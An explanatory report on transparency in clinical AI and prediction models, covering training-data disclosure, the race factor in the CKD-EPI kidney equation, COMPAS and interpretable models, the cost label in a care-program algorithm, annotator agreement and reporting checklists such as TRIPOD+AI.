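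Developers should not take too much reassurance from the results of Alloula and colleagues, who used coarse categories such as white and non-white. They warn that a null result for these categories doesn't show that ethnicity is irrelevant. They also ran most of their experiments by adjusting a model already trained on data from every group, and the effects were larger when they trained models from scratch.

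Balanced data don't guarantee equal performance. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* describes a study of 56 algorithms that detect abnormal heart rhythms, in which accuracy differed by 39% between Black and Asian patients even though the overall figures were similar. The review attributes such gaps partly to the training objective, because a model trained to minimize total error can perform poorly for a small group even when the data are fairly balanced. Retraining with a constraint on group differences reduced the gap considerably but lowered performance modestly.

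A model can score higher in a group whose patients vary more in risk, because people who differ a lot are easier to rank. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, studied a model that predicts which surgical patients will still be using opioids months later. Black patients made up less than 5% of the sample, yet the area under the curve was 0.93 for them and 0.86 for White patients. When the team matched each Black patient with one or two White patients of similar age, pain and health, the figure for the matched White patients rose to 0.88 or 0.89, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The Black patients varied more in risk, so their higher score doesn't show that the model suits them better. At a fixed threshold, the model also raised more false alarms among Black patients.

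These studies suggest that the makeup of the training data can help identify which groups a model should be tested on, but is a poor substitute for that testing. They also suggest that demographic tables omit some of the variables that matter most, such as the scanner, the camera view and the hospital.

### Shortcuts in well-described data

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with the disease. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which prints a small mark in the corner of each image. A model can learn to associate the mark with pneumonia. It will then score well on other images from that hospital and badly at a hospital where every patient gets the portable machine. The developer could disclose the hospital, the dates, the patients' ages and both machines without anybody noticing the problem.

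Alderman and colleagues note that algorithms have inferred patients' race without being trained to do so. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* adds that models can detect race, sex and age from electrocardiograms, which raises the concern that they use these traits instead of signs of disease.

The skin-lesion experiment by Alloula and colleagues shows how much the source of an image can matter even in well-described data. The dataset recorded where each image came from, but a reader who knew from its documentation that there were several sources could not have known that accuracy would fall by almost 10% on a source left out of training. The drop doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because the sources may also have differed in their patients or in how doctors photographed the lesions. Whatever the cause, a hospital whose images were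 not in the training data faces much the same risk of lower accuracy.

The same risk appears in clinical use. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* compared AI tools with human practitioners in real clinical settings. In the country or city where developers had built the tools, AI was more accurate than the practitioners (82.9% against 77.3%). Elsewhere, AI scored 74.1% and the practitioners 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Shortcuts are one possible cause of AI's lower accuracy elsewhere, along with different patients and equipment.

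Describing a dataset in more detail helps only if the description covers the right variable. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used a chest X-ray collection with unusually detailed information about patients and how staff took the images. A model trained on 178,684 of the images to detect enlarged hearts performed only slightly differently across the listed groups. The researchers then used an algorithm to sort the images by visual similarity and look for unlisted groups. This search requires the images themselves, not just a summary table. Its results need careful interpretation because the disease can be more common in some groups than in others, and that alone changes measured performance.

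### The privacy objection

The details that would make a data disclosure useful are often sensitive. In an extreme example from Alderman and colleagues, a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution in some countries. Removing names does not fully protect people, since a rare characteristic can identify someone, especially if several datasets about the same people are linked. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* (Couture, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 243 articles and found concern that insurers and employers could discriminate on the basis of health data even after anonymization. The risk extends to people who never took part in the research but share a trait with those who did.

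Ng and colleagues point out that privacy laws and contracts can lead data holders to delete demographic information before they share a dataset. Developers who use the dataset then can't check whether their model treats demographic groups differently.

Aggregate tables meet most of the objection to sharing patient data. STANDING Together recommends them where individual data could identify or endanger someone, and it recommends descriptive summaries even when a company withholds the data for commercial reasons. Reporting that 137 of 814 test patients were Black doesn't expose anyone. Very small groups are harder to protect, because a table showing that the only two Alaska Native patients had severe pneumonia might identify them. A developer can report "fewer than ten" instead, which protects the patients and still shows that the group is too small to assess. Tables also limit what readers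 can learn, because separate totals for age, sex and race don't show how many elderly Black women had sepsis.

People with controlled access to the records can answer such questions. An approved researcher can work with the records under an agreement, or an auditor can examine them in confidence, as Hayes and colleagues suggested for trade secrets. Either can count the records with any combination of characteristics and check the published totals, but everyone else has to trust the person with access.

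Another proposal is to release synthetic data, artificial records that resemble real ones. *Toward an Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (Hernandez-Boussard, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop at the US National Institutes of Health whose participants saw some promise in this. But they stressed that nobody can judge whether synthetic data suit a task without knowing where the data came from and how they were generated. Synthetic records therefore still need to come with information about the real ones.

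None of these replies fully addresses harm to groups, since an accurate table can still reinforce prejudice. Trust also affects who is represented in the data. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* cites a survey in which 64% of patients from racial and ethnic minorities were comfortable with the use of their medical data to train AI. The review argues that the communities least willing to share data, often because of past exploitation, are already missing from it. A developer who is careless with privacy may therefore end up with less representative data. Although privacy is a strong reason to withhold patients' records, it is a weak reason to withhold counts.

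### When the developer doesn't know the training text

The developer of a sepsis score can usually find out which patients' data its model was trained on. A company that sells an assistant for drafting replies to patients, however, may have built it on another company's language model. It can describe the example replies it used to adapt the model and the parts of the health record that the assistant reads, but it may not know what text the underlying model was trained on, so it may be unable to tell a hospital.

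Gebru and colleagues described an early form of this problem, in which many datasets come from websites or social media and their creators have no way to ask the people involved for consent or demographic details. It is also hard to define "representative" for such text. A table of ages and sexes can't describe a medical textbook, a parent's forum post or a drug advertisement the way it describes a group of patients. Alderman and colleagues say they didn't design their recommendations specifically for large general-purpose models, but they think the recommendations are still relevant.

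Even a complete list of the training text might be less useful than it sounds. According to Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues, researchers don't yet understand well how the properties of training text affect the correctness of a model's outputs. A hospital that learned that 2% of the text was medical couldn't use that figure to work out an error rate for drafted replies.

The list could still show whether the training text included private or licensed material, and whether the model had already seen the questions used to test it. If a company tests its assistant on published exam questions that were in the training text, a high score may partly reflect memory. A company that doesn't know what the training text contained can't rule this out, but it can largely avoid the problem by testing on recent, unpublished records.

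Testing can also reveal bias without access to the training data. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a leading model that works with both images and text on five public datasets and found systematic bias. All five datasets gave patients' sex and age, and two also gave race. For tools built on such models, the most useful data disclosure is probably a description of the test data. For the rest, the company can follow the STANDING Together rule that missing documentation should be stated and explained. A company may be uncomfortable stating in a fact sheet that it does not know what text the underlying model learned from, but a hospital can use that information.

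### What a clinician and a regulator can verify

A clinician can use a data disclosure to check whether a model was trained on patients like hers. If a sepsis model was trained only on adults, she has good reason to distrust its score for a child. Even if the training data included many similar patients, she can't infer from that how accurate the score is for them. She also can't tell from the disclosure alone whether its description of the data is true.

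Data disclosure helps regulators more in exposing weak claims than in confirming strong ones. A regulator with the same document can check that the groups add up to the total and that the dates are consistent with the equipment. If the document gives the number of diseased patients in each group, the regulator can also calculate how precise any claim about a group could be. The pneumonia test set had 33 patients aged 85 or over, so a claim of high accuracy in that age group would deserve little confidence.

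Dataset documentation can't confirm its own accuracy, and Gebru and colleagues say that datasheets are not meant as proof of what a dataset contains. The underlying records can also be wrong. *IHRAS*, a paper on automated chest X-ray reports, describes a sample in which some patients were recorded as over 400 years old. The median age was a plausible 50, so a summary table might not have revealed the errors.

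Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted third parties to be able to verify where data came from. A regulator with access to the records could check whether the description of the data is accurate by tracing a sample of records back to the hospitals, looking for patients who appear in both the training and test data, and recounting the groups. To find out whether the tool works for a particular group, someone still has to test it on enough patients from that group.

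## Algorithmic transparency

Algorithmic transparency covers the model itself, including how it turns a new patient's record into a score. A developer could fully document its patients without explaining this. A vendor that names its model type and a research group that publishes its whole formula both provide some algorithmic transparency, but readers can do far more with the formula.

### Grades of openness

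| What the developer offers | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model type | "Gradient-boosted trees" | Guess at typical weaknesses |
| List of inputs | Age, heart rate, lactate, antibiotic orders | Spot an input that is unreliable or objectionable |
| Equation or weights | Every number needed to compute a score | Recompute any score and measure the effect of any input |
| A model simple enough to follow | A short formula or a table of points | Predict how a score will change, and notice when it makes no sense |

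Readers can spot some possible problems with a model from a list of its inputs. For example, if a sepsis score includes antibiotic orders as an input, it may rise because a doctor already suspects an infection, in which case she learns nothing from the alert that follows. Readers need the model's weights to find out how much the order affects the score.

Publishing more about a finished model doesn't make the model any simpler. A small language model might have seven billion weights and use nearly all of them to produce each word. A company that posts those weights online has disclosed the numbers needed to compute an output, but nobody can follow how the model produces it. Someone doing one multiplication per second would need about 220 years to work out the first word by hand, and would understand little more at the end, because a single weight rarely stands for anything as recognizable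 as age or blood pressure.

Many tools fall somewhere in between. One small decision tree reads like a flowchart, but a few hundred of them added together do not.

*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) draws a related distinction between being able to predict a system's result and knowing how the system works. It also quotes an intensive-care clinician from an earlier interview study who "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are". That request makes sense for a short formula, but a company could disclose the full equation and every weight of a large neural network without helping the clinician.

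### The kidney equation

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), roughly the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. To measure it directly, staff give the patient a marker substance and track how fast the body clears it. This is slow, so laboratories usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

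In 2009 a US research group, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), published a formula for this estimate. It is much simpler than most AI tools, but the group made it in the same basic way, by fitting weights to data from 8,254 people whose GFR researchers had measured. *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility*, a study of diabetes patients, prints it in full, and it can be written as

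GFR = 141 × (C/k)^p × 0.993^A × S × R

C is the creatinine level in milligrams per deciliter, A is the patient's age, and k is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The exponent p is −1.209 if C is above k. Otherwise it is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. S is 1.018 for women and 1 for men, and R, the race factor, is 1.159 for Black patients and 1 for everyone else. The result is in milliliters per minute, adjusted to a standard body size.

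For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, dividing the level by 0.9 gives 4, and 4^−1.209 is 0.187. The age term is 0.993^50, or 0.704, and S is 1. Multiplying 141 by 0.187 and 0.704 gives about 18.6. If the man is Black, the last factor raises his estimate to 21.5.

This difference can affect how soon a patient gets a transplant, because candidates with more waiting time generally get a kidney sooner. Poff (2022), in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate*, a briefing for the board of the US transplant network, explains that an adult on the kidney list starts to earn waiting time when their GFR is 20 or less, or when they start regular dialysis. Under the 2009 formula, a White man with these results would have started earning time when a Black man would not.

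Anyone with a calculator can extend this beyond one patient. Dividing 20 by 1.159 gives 17.3, so the factor could keep any Black candidate not yet on dialysis from reaching the threshold if their estimate without it would have been between 17.3 and 20. Given the equation's exponent, a Black patient needed a creatinine level about 13% higher than a White patient of the same age and sex to reach the threshold. The factor also raised an estimate as much as being 21 years younger would have.

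*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* applied the kidney function formula to national survey data with and without the race factor. Removing the factor would put the estimated kidney function of about 981,000 more Black adults nationwide below 60, the usual cutoff for chronic kidney disease. The share of Black adults below that cutoff would rise from 5.8% to 10.4%.

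When a formula is published, readers can also catch mistakes in other people's accounts of it by checking the original. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, misprints the factor as 1.59, which would give the man in the example an estimate of 29.5.

### Why the race factor lasted

The formula's race factor was public from 2009 to 2021, and an older formula had used a larger one, 1.212. Readers could see exactly what the factor did, but they could not learn from the formula why it included race or whether it should. Algorithmic transparency is supposed to cover a model's assumptions, and a developer can publish every number in an equation without stating any of those assumptions.

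The reasoning behind the 1.159 coefficient was in the surrounding research. Black participants in kidney studies had higher average creatinine than White participants with a similar measured GFR. Investigators suggested that greater muscle mass caused this, according to the pharmacists' review. The CKD-EPI researchers had incomplete data on muscle mass, so they used race, age and sex as a stand-in. The coefficient was therefore an average difference between two groups of study participants, although in the formula it looked like a fact about Black people's bodies.

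Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in plain sight*, warned that race-adjusted algorithms could cause diagnostic errors and delay care. Some institutions simply stopped applying the factor, which they could do without anyone's permission because the formula was public. CKD-EPI took a different route in 2021. It fitted the model again to the same 8,254 people with race left out, which changed the other numbers slightly:

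GFR = 142 × (C/k)^p × 0.9938^A × S

(S is now 1.012 for women. The exponent p is −1.200 if C is above k, and otherwise −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men.) The 50-year-old man gets 19.7 whatever his race. This falls between the two old estimates because the new fit averages over everyone in the data, about 32% of whom were Black. A different share of Black people in the data would have changed the errors within each group, so a reader who has the whole formula still needs to know whose data went into it.

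CKD-EPI then compared the options with measured GFR in 4,050 other people, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median error of each.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, without race but with a second blood marker, cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

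On these figures, deleting the factor increased the typical error for Black patients, but near the transplant threshold it seems to have reduced the error. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* looked at Black participants whose measured GFR was between 15 and 45. Their estimates averaged 3.1 too high with the factor and 1.7 too low without it. The two findings are compatible because multiplying by 1.159 adds about 3 to an estimate of 20 but 14 to an estimate of 90, and most Black participants in CKD-EPI's comparison had fairly healthy kidneys.

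The formula shows that the factor raised estimates by 15.9%, but researchers needed measured GFR to find out whether this increase was justified.

The transplant network (OPTN) barred race-based formulas in July 2022. Since January 2023 it has required hospitals to correct the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old formulas had held back. To qualify, a candidate needs documents showing that their estimate was over 20 with the race factor and would have been 20 or less without it. A hospital can produce these documents only if it knows the formula. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 21,000 Black candidates gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. Their transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then leveled off. This before-and-after comparison was made while transplants were increasing overall, so the correction may not explain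 the whole rise.

The 2021 formula has not replaced the old one everywhere. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes uneven adoption among US health systems. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that the European laboratory federation still supports the 2009 formula without separate values for Black patients. *The new GFR equations* (2023), a commentary, raises the concern that the new formula could also harm Black patients. A Black patient with a lower estimate may reach the transplant list sooner, but may also get a smaller dose of a drug or miss out on one that doctors avoid when kidney function is low.

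### A score with the weights left out

Courts across the United States use COMPAS, a commercial product, to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. The dispute over this score shows how the argument over race might have gone if CKD-EPI had kept its numbers secret. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that COMPAS uses 137 variables from a questionnaire, and that its maker's documentation states which questions are used in which parts of the score. The documentation also includes a formula for the risk of violent crime, but with the letter "w" in place of every weight.

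The documentation describes the score as a weighted sum in which only current age and age at first arrest lower a person's risk. Rudin and colleagues tested part of this without access to the formula. People with no criminal history before their current arrest should have the lowest scores for their age. If the documentation is right, those lowest scores should fall along a straight line when plotted against age. In data from Broward County, Florida, the slope changed with age. The general score dropped by 0.056 per year up to about age 33, by 0.032 per year from there to 50, and by 0.021 per year after that.

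The bend matters because the news organization ProPublica assumed a straight line in the analysis that led it to conclude COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Rudin and colleagues argue that the score does not necessarily depend on race once the analysis accounts for the bend. They may be right, but they admit that only the designers could confirm their reconstruction. In the kidney dispute, by contrast, everyone agreed that the factor was 1.159, so they could argue about whether it was justified.

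The list of questions was still useful. Rudin and colleagues used it to decide which defendants should have the lowest scores, and they could hardly have started this work if the company had also kept the inputs secret. Developers usually defend such secrecy as a way to protect their investment.

### Do readable models cost accuracy?

Rudin and colleagues want courts to use models that are simple to begin with, which researchers call inherently interpretable, rather than have companies merely publish complicated ones. Staff enter much of the COMPAS data by hand, and a typing error among 137 variables is hard to notice. A defendant could spot an error in a model that uses age and a count of past crimes. Rudin and colleagues also consider it unfair in itself to make life-changing decisions about people who cannot check the reasoning.

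Rudin and colleagues report that interpretable models predicted repeat offenses as well as opaque ones on several datasets, including the one from Broward County, and that a judge could memorize some of them. They are replying to the usual objection that complicated models are more accurate, which in medicine would mean that choosing a readable model leads to more missed diagnoses.

That is good evidence about repeat offenses, where a few meaningful facts seem to provide most of the information. Some medical problems look similar. When CKD-EPI developed its 2009 formula, it tried adding diabetes, transplant history, weight and interactions between variables, but none of them improved the estimates substantially. Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine helped more. It raised the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value from about 87% to about 91%, in both Black and other participants,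 and the formula still fits on one line.

Comparisons between finished products are harder to interpret. Epic's second sepsis model, which uses decision trees, is less readable than its first and ranked patients better in outside tests. But Epic had also changed the definition of sepsis used to train it, and the hospitals had tuned it on their own patients, so the results don't show how much the decision trees contributed.

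Images are a harder case for Rudin's position. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, so no short formula over pixels is likely to find pneumonia. A developer can sometimes make the final step readable. To check for an enlarged heart, a neural network could measure the width of the heart and of the chest on an X-ray, and a simple rule could then compare the two. A doctor could check those measurements with a ruler, even though she can't follow how the network found the edges. Bakumenko and colleagues recommend something similar for tools that combine several models, such as one for vital signs and one for clinical notes. If the tool adds the models' results using published weights, readers can at least see how much each model counts.

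Whether a readable model is less accurate probably depends on the task, and a developer can find out by training a simple model on the same data and reporting both results. A hospital may prefer the simple model, which its staff can check, if the complicated one catches only one more case of sepsis in a thousand, but that choice would be hard to justify if the difference were one in ten. The kidney formula also shows the limits of readability, because it was as easy to follow as any model in medicine and its race factor still lasted twelve years.

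### Language models and their versions

The developers of many of the strongest language models keep the weights closed, so customers send text to the developer's computers and get text back. A vendor that builds an assistant on such a model may be able to disclose little more about the model than its name. The vendor can still disclose what kinds of input the model receives. For a tool that drafts replies to patients, these include the patient's message, the parts of the health record that the software selects, and the vendor's standing instructions to the model. A hospital would want to know, for example, if the software never selects the allergy list.

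Closed weights also make it hard to know whether the model has changed. The kidney formulas include the year in their names, so a doctor who sees a Black patient's estimate fall from 21.5 to 19.7 can check whether the patient's kidneys got worse or the laboratory switched formulas. But a company can replace the language model behind a product without changing the product's name. Suppose a hospital grades 500 drafted replies in March and finds four dangerous errors. If the company changes the model in April, the hospital may not know that its error rate is for a tool it no longer uses. A change in the company's instructions to the model can have the same effect.

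Some companies let customers stay on a fixed, dated version of a model, which prevents changes until the company retires that version. A hospital can also ask for a contract that requires notice of model changes, and it can rerun the same test messages every week. A shift across hundreds of drafts is much better evidence that the model has changed than one different draft, which could differ by chance because language models usually generate words partly at random.

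With open weights, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. A hospital can then keep its own copy and check that it hasn't changed by computing a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. Other researchers can test the same model, and patients' messages can stay on the hospital's computers. However, the model's faults remain until someone at the hospital installs a newer version.

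Open weights provide only partial transparency. The developer may not have released the training text, and a vendor that builds on an open model can still hide the instructions it gives the model. No one can tell by reading the weights why a draft recommended ibuprofen to a patient with failing kidneys.

### What a clinician and a regulator can check with it

A clinician who has a short formula for estimating kidney function can recompute a patient's result, catch a creatinine value in the wrong units, and see whether the formula uses race. Even with only the list of inputs, she can recognize when an estimate may be unreliable. Muscle produces creatinine, so any estimate that relies on it may be wrong for a bodybuilder or a patient who has lost a leg, and she can order a different test. She can use a large neural network's input list in the same way, but she can't recompute its output at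 the bedside.

A regulator has more time and can use a computer, so published weights are useful to it even when nobody can interpret them by reading. It can run the vendor's software on thousands of test cases and check that the results match the published model. It can change one input, such as race or age, and measure how far the scores move. It can also compare digital fingerprints of the model files to check that a hospital is running the model the regulator reviewed. If the vendor discloses only the model type and the inputs, a regulator with access to the software can still experiment with it, but has no published model to compare the results with.

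Knowing a tool's weights is not enough to find out how accurate it is. The CKD-EPI researchers wrote the 2009 formula for estimating kidney function themselves, but they needed new measurements from 579 Black participants to find that it overestimated those participants' kidney function by a median of 3.7 mL/min/1.73 m².

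## Process transparency

Readers could see every number in the 2009 kidney formula but not the researchers' reasons for including race. Process transparency is meant to supply those reasons. A good record of a tool's development lists the developer's choice at each step, who made it and when, and which alternatives they rejected. These choices matter because a tool can have accurate data and correct code and still be wrong for its purpose.

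### The question and the label

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use software to help decide whom to enroll. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used commercial tool and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

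Health systems want to enroll the patients who would benefit most, but benefit is hard to predict, so they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The tool's developer chose a patient's total medical costs in the following year as the label for need. The tool therefore predicts costs as a proxy for need, which is itself a proxy for benefit. Both steps were understandable. Sicker patients usually cost more, insurance claims record everyone's costs, and the programs exist partly to save money.

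Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The tool scored them using the previous year's insurance claims, including ages, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for its program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the tool's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. But the tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicts costs accurately will understate how sick Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues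 suggest several possible reasons for the lower costs, including poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes.

To estimate the size of the effect, the team simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Weiner and colleagues describe this as an increase in care for Black patients, which could wrongly suggest that 46.5% of Black patients would get help. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no tool would have in advance.

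A second experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. The team trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
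| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which is a drawback only for health systems that want to find them.

To find the fault, someone had to doubt that cost was a fair measure of need and compare the tool's scores with a separate measure of health. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because they had the tool's inputs, scores and label, together with the patients' medical records. Data transparency would not have exposed the fault, because the hospital's records included thousands of Black patients and nothing suggests that the cost figures were wrong. Someone reading the code would have seen that the tool ignored race and predicted cost, as its developer intended.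 Even a test of accuracy would have been reassuring if it compared the predictions with recorded costs.

Disclosing the label would probably not have been enough. The use of cost was already public, since an actuarial society had evaluated ten of the most widely used tools by how well they predicted it. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. It seems that nobody had the job of connecting these two facts. A developer who has to explain in writing why cost is a good label for need is more likely to notice the problem, or at least gives readers a claim they can test.

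After the team contacted the tool's maker, the company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Who labeled the cases

Insurance claims record costs automatically, but for many tools clinicians have to read and label cases. For example, two clinicians might each label the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia.

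| | Clinician B: pneumonia | Clinician B: no pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: pneumonia | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Clinician A: no pneumonia | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80% of the X-rays, which sounds good. But two people who each picked 20% of the X-rays at random would also agree often. Both would say "pneumonia" on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and both would say "no pneumonia" on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, for a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this:

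kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The low figure makes sense, because the clinicians agree on only 10 of the 30 X-rays on which at least one of them saw pneumonia. If each had found pneumonia on half the X-rays, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. A developer should therefore report both kappa and how often each annotator used each label.

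When annotators disagree, models trained on their labels disagree too. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues had 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital rate how ill the patient was in each of the same 60 cases. The consultants rated each patient from A to E, using six facts such as heart rate and blood pressure. Their agreement was 0.383 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The team then trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another intensive-care dataset. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48.

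Carelessness doesn't seem to explain all of this. Two of the consultants graded consistently enough for a model to learn their labels well, yet one put 22 of the 60 cases in the middle grade and the other put 2 there. Their two models agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.27. A hospital that installed one of these models would unknowingly be using one consultant's idea of severe illness.

Developers often settle disagreements by majority vote, which can hide the disagreement. Sylolypavan and colleagues trained one model on the majority label of all 11 consultants and another on the majority label of only those whose grading a model could reproduce well. The all-consultant model had an F1 score of 0.254 and the selective one 0.438, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. This is weak evidence for selective voting, because there were only 60 training cases,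 the models mostly performed poorly, and the advantage was slight in one later test. Selective voting may also exclude the consultants who think hardest about difficult cases. Still, the size of the difference is a good reason to disclose the voting rule.

### Exclusions, model selection and thresholds

A developer might drop the cases on which annotators disagreed from the test set, because nobody can be sure of the right label. Suppose 20% of cases are disputed, and the tool gets 95% of the clear cases right but would get only 60% of the disputed ones right if a panel settled their labels. The tool would score 95% on the reduced test set but 88% on all cases. A hospital needs the 88% figure because its patients will include the disputed cases.

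Other patients never enter the data. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) discuss this in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, a paper on discrimination law whose main example is hiring. An employer can observe job performance only for the people it hired, and its reasons for hiring them may not appear in the data. They call this the selective labels problem. Similarly, a model that predicts biopsy results can learn only from patients whom doctors chose to biopsy. If doctors biopsied women only when the signs were obvious, the model would learn little about women with early disease.

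Model selection can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 models, each with a true sensitivity of 80%, on a test set with 50 sepsis patients. Chance alone typically moves each result by about 6 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will probably score around 90%. This assumes that the models make unrelated errors. Real models tend to miss the same patients, so the effect would be smaller. If the developer reports only the best model, readers see a sensitivity of 90% and cannot know that 19 others were tried. The usual safeguard is to choose the model on one set of patients and test it once on a "hold-out" set that nobody has used.

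A threshold chosen to give good results on the test patients has the same weakness. A threshold also determines who gets help, often for reasons that have little to do with medicine. For example, if a program has room for 3% of patients, a hospital might automatically select the patients with the top 3% of scores. A patient who would qualify at a hospital with healthier patients could then miss out at one with sicker patients. Staff who see only "high risk" on the screen may take it as a medical judgment, even though the label partly depends on how many nurses are available.

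### Unreported tests and later changes

A vendor could test a tool at six hospitals and publish accurate results from only the best three. Readers can detect this selective reporting only if they know which tests the vendor planned, so researchers often register a study and publish its protocol, or plan, before they have results.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, has items on the study's protocol and registration. Authors can satisfy these items by stating that they had no protocol and did not register the study, which at least warns the reader. Collins and colleagues cite reviews finding that studies of prediction models often leave out key details and overstate their conclusions.

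Their own project shows why a published plan is useful. They surveyed experts about which items to include, and their protocol required 70% support for an item to go forward. The item on involving patients and the public got 69%, but the steering group kept it for discussion, and it is now in the checklist. This was probably a sensible decision, but readers can tell it was an exception only because the researchers published the 70% rule beforehand and then reported the vote.

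The record also has to continue after release, because hospitals tune models and vendors replace them. A model that nobody changes can become unreliable too. Kleinberg and colleagues borrow the term "zombie predictions" for the output of a tool whose training data reflect conditions that no longer exist. They point out that public agencies often cannot afford the vendor's updates. For the care program tool, a change in drug prices or insurance coverage could alter which patients are expensive without altering who is sick. A record should therefore include the date of the last retraining, or state that the model has never been retrained.

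### What to write down and what to keep

TRIPOD+AI has 27 items, divided into 52 parts, and many of them concern the choices described above. Authors should define the label, explain why they chose it, and state whether they assessed it consistently across social groups. If labeling required judgment, they should describe the annotators' qualifications and demographics. They should also give reasons for leaving out data, list all the steps in building the model, and explain how they chose any threshold.

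The care program tool shows how much such a checklist would help. Its maker could truthfully have reported that it measured costs in the same way for everyone, because the bias lay in the relationship between cost and need. An item on known health inequalities between groups would have been more useful, because a complete answer would have mentioned the lower spending on Black patients. A careful reader would still have had to connect this with the label, though the checklist would have made that easier.

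Collins and colleagues stress that TRIPOD+AI does not measure quality. A study can satisfy it by honestly reporting poor methods. Reviewers use a companion tool, PROBAST+AI, to judge a study's quality and risk of bias. *Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design* says that PROBAST+AI draws attention to problems that arise when developers define or measure inputs differently across participants. The paper also argues for involving patients in these choices. In one project to predict deaths, a patient adviser pointed out that accuracy could depend on whether people took their prescribed medication, which the researchers had not considered. However, reviewers using PROBAST+AI must rely mostly on the study's own report, and they cannot judge an exclusion that nobody mentioned.

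An obvious objection to process records is that developers write them themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues partly answer this objection. They would require developers to keep the label they chose, the candidate inputs and the training sample, as well as a description of these materials. The candidate inputs are needed because a finished model's inputs don't show which other facts the developer considered or withheld. An outside party could then rerun the training. If it got much more accurate predictions from the same materials, it would have reason to suspect that the developer had trained the model badly or interfered with the result.

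The outside party could also train a model on a different label and compare whom the two models select. Obermeyer and colleagues did this for the care program tool, and one of them, Sendhil Mullainathan, also co-wrote the legal paper. Storing the choice of label also lets investigators check a company's reason for it. If the company says it chose the label to reflect its values, they can compare that claim with years of its other documents.

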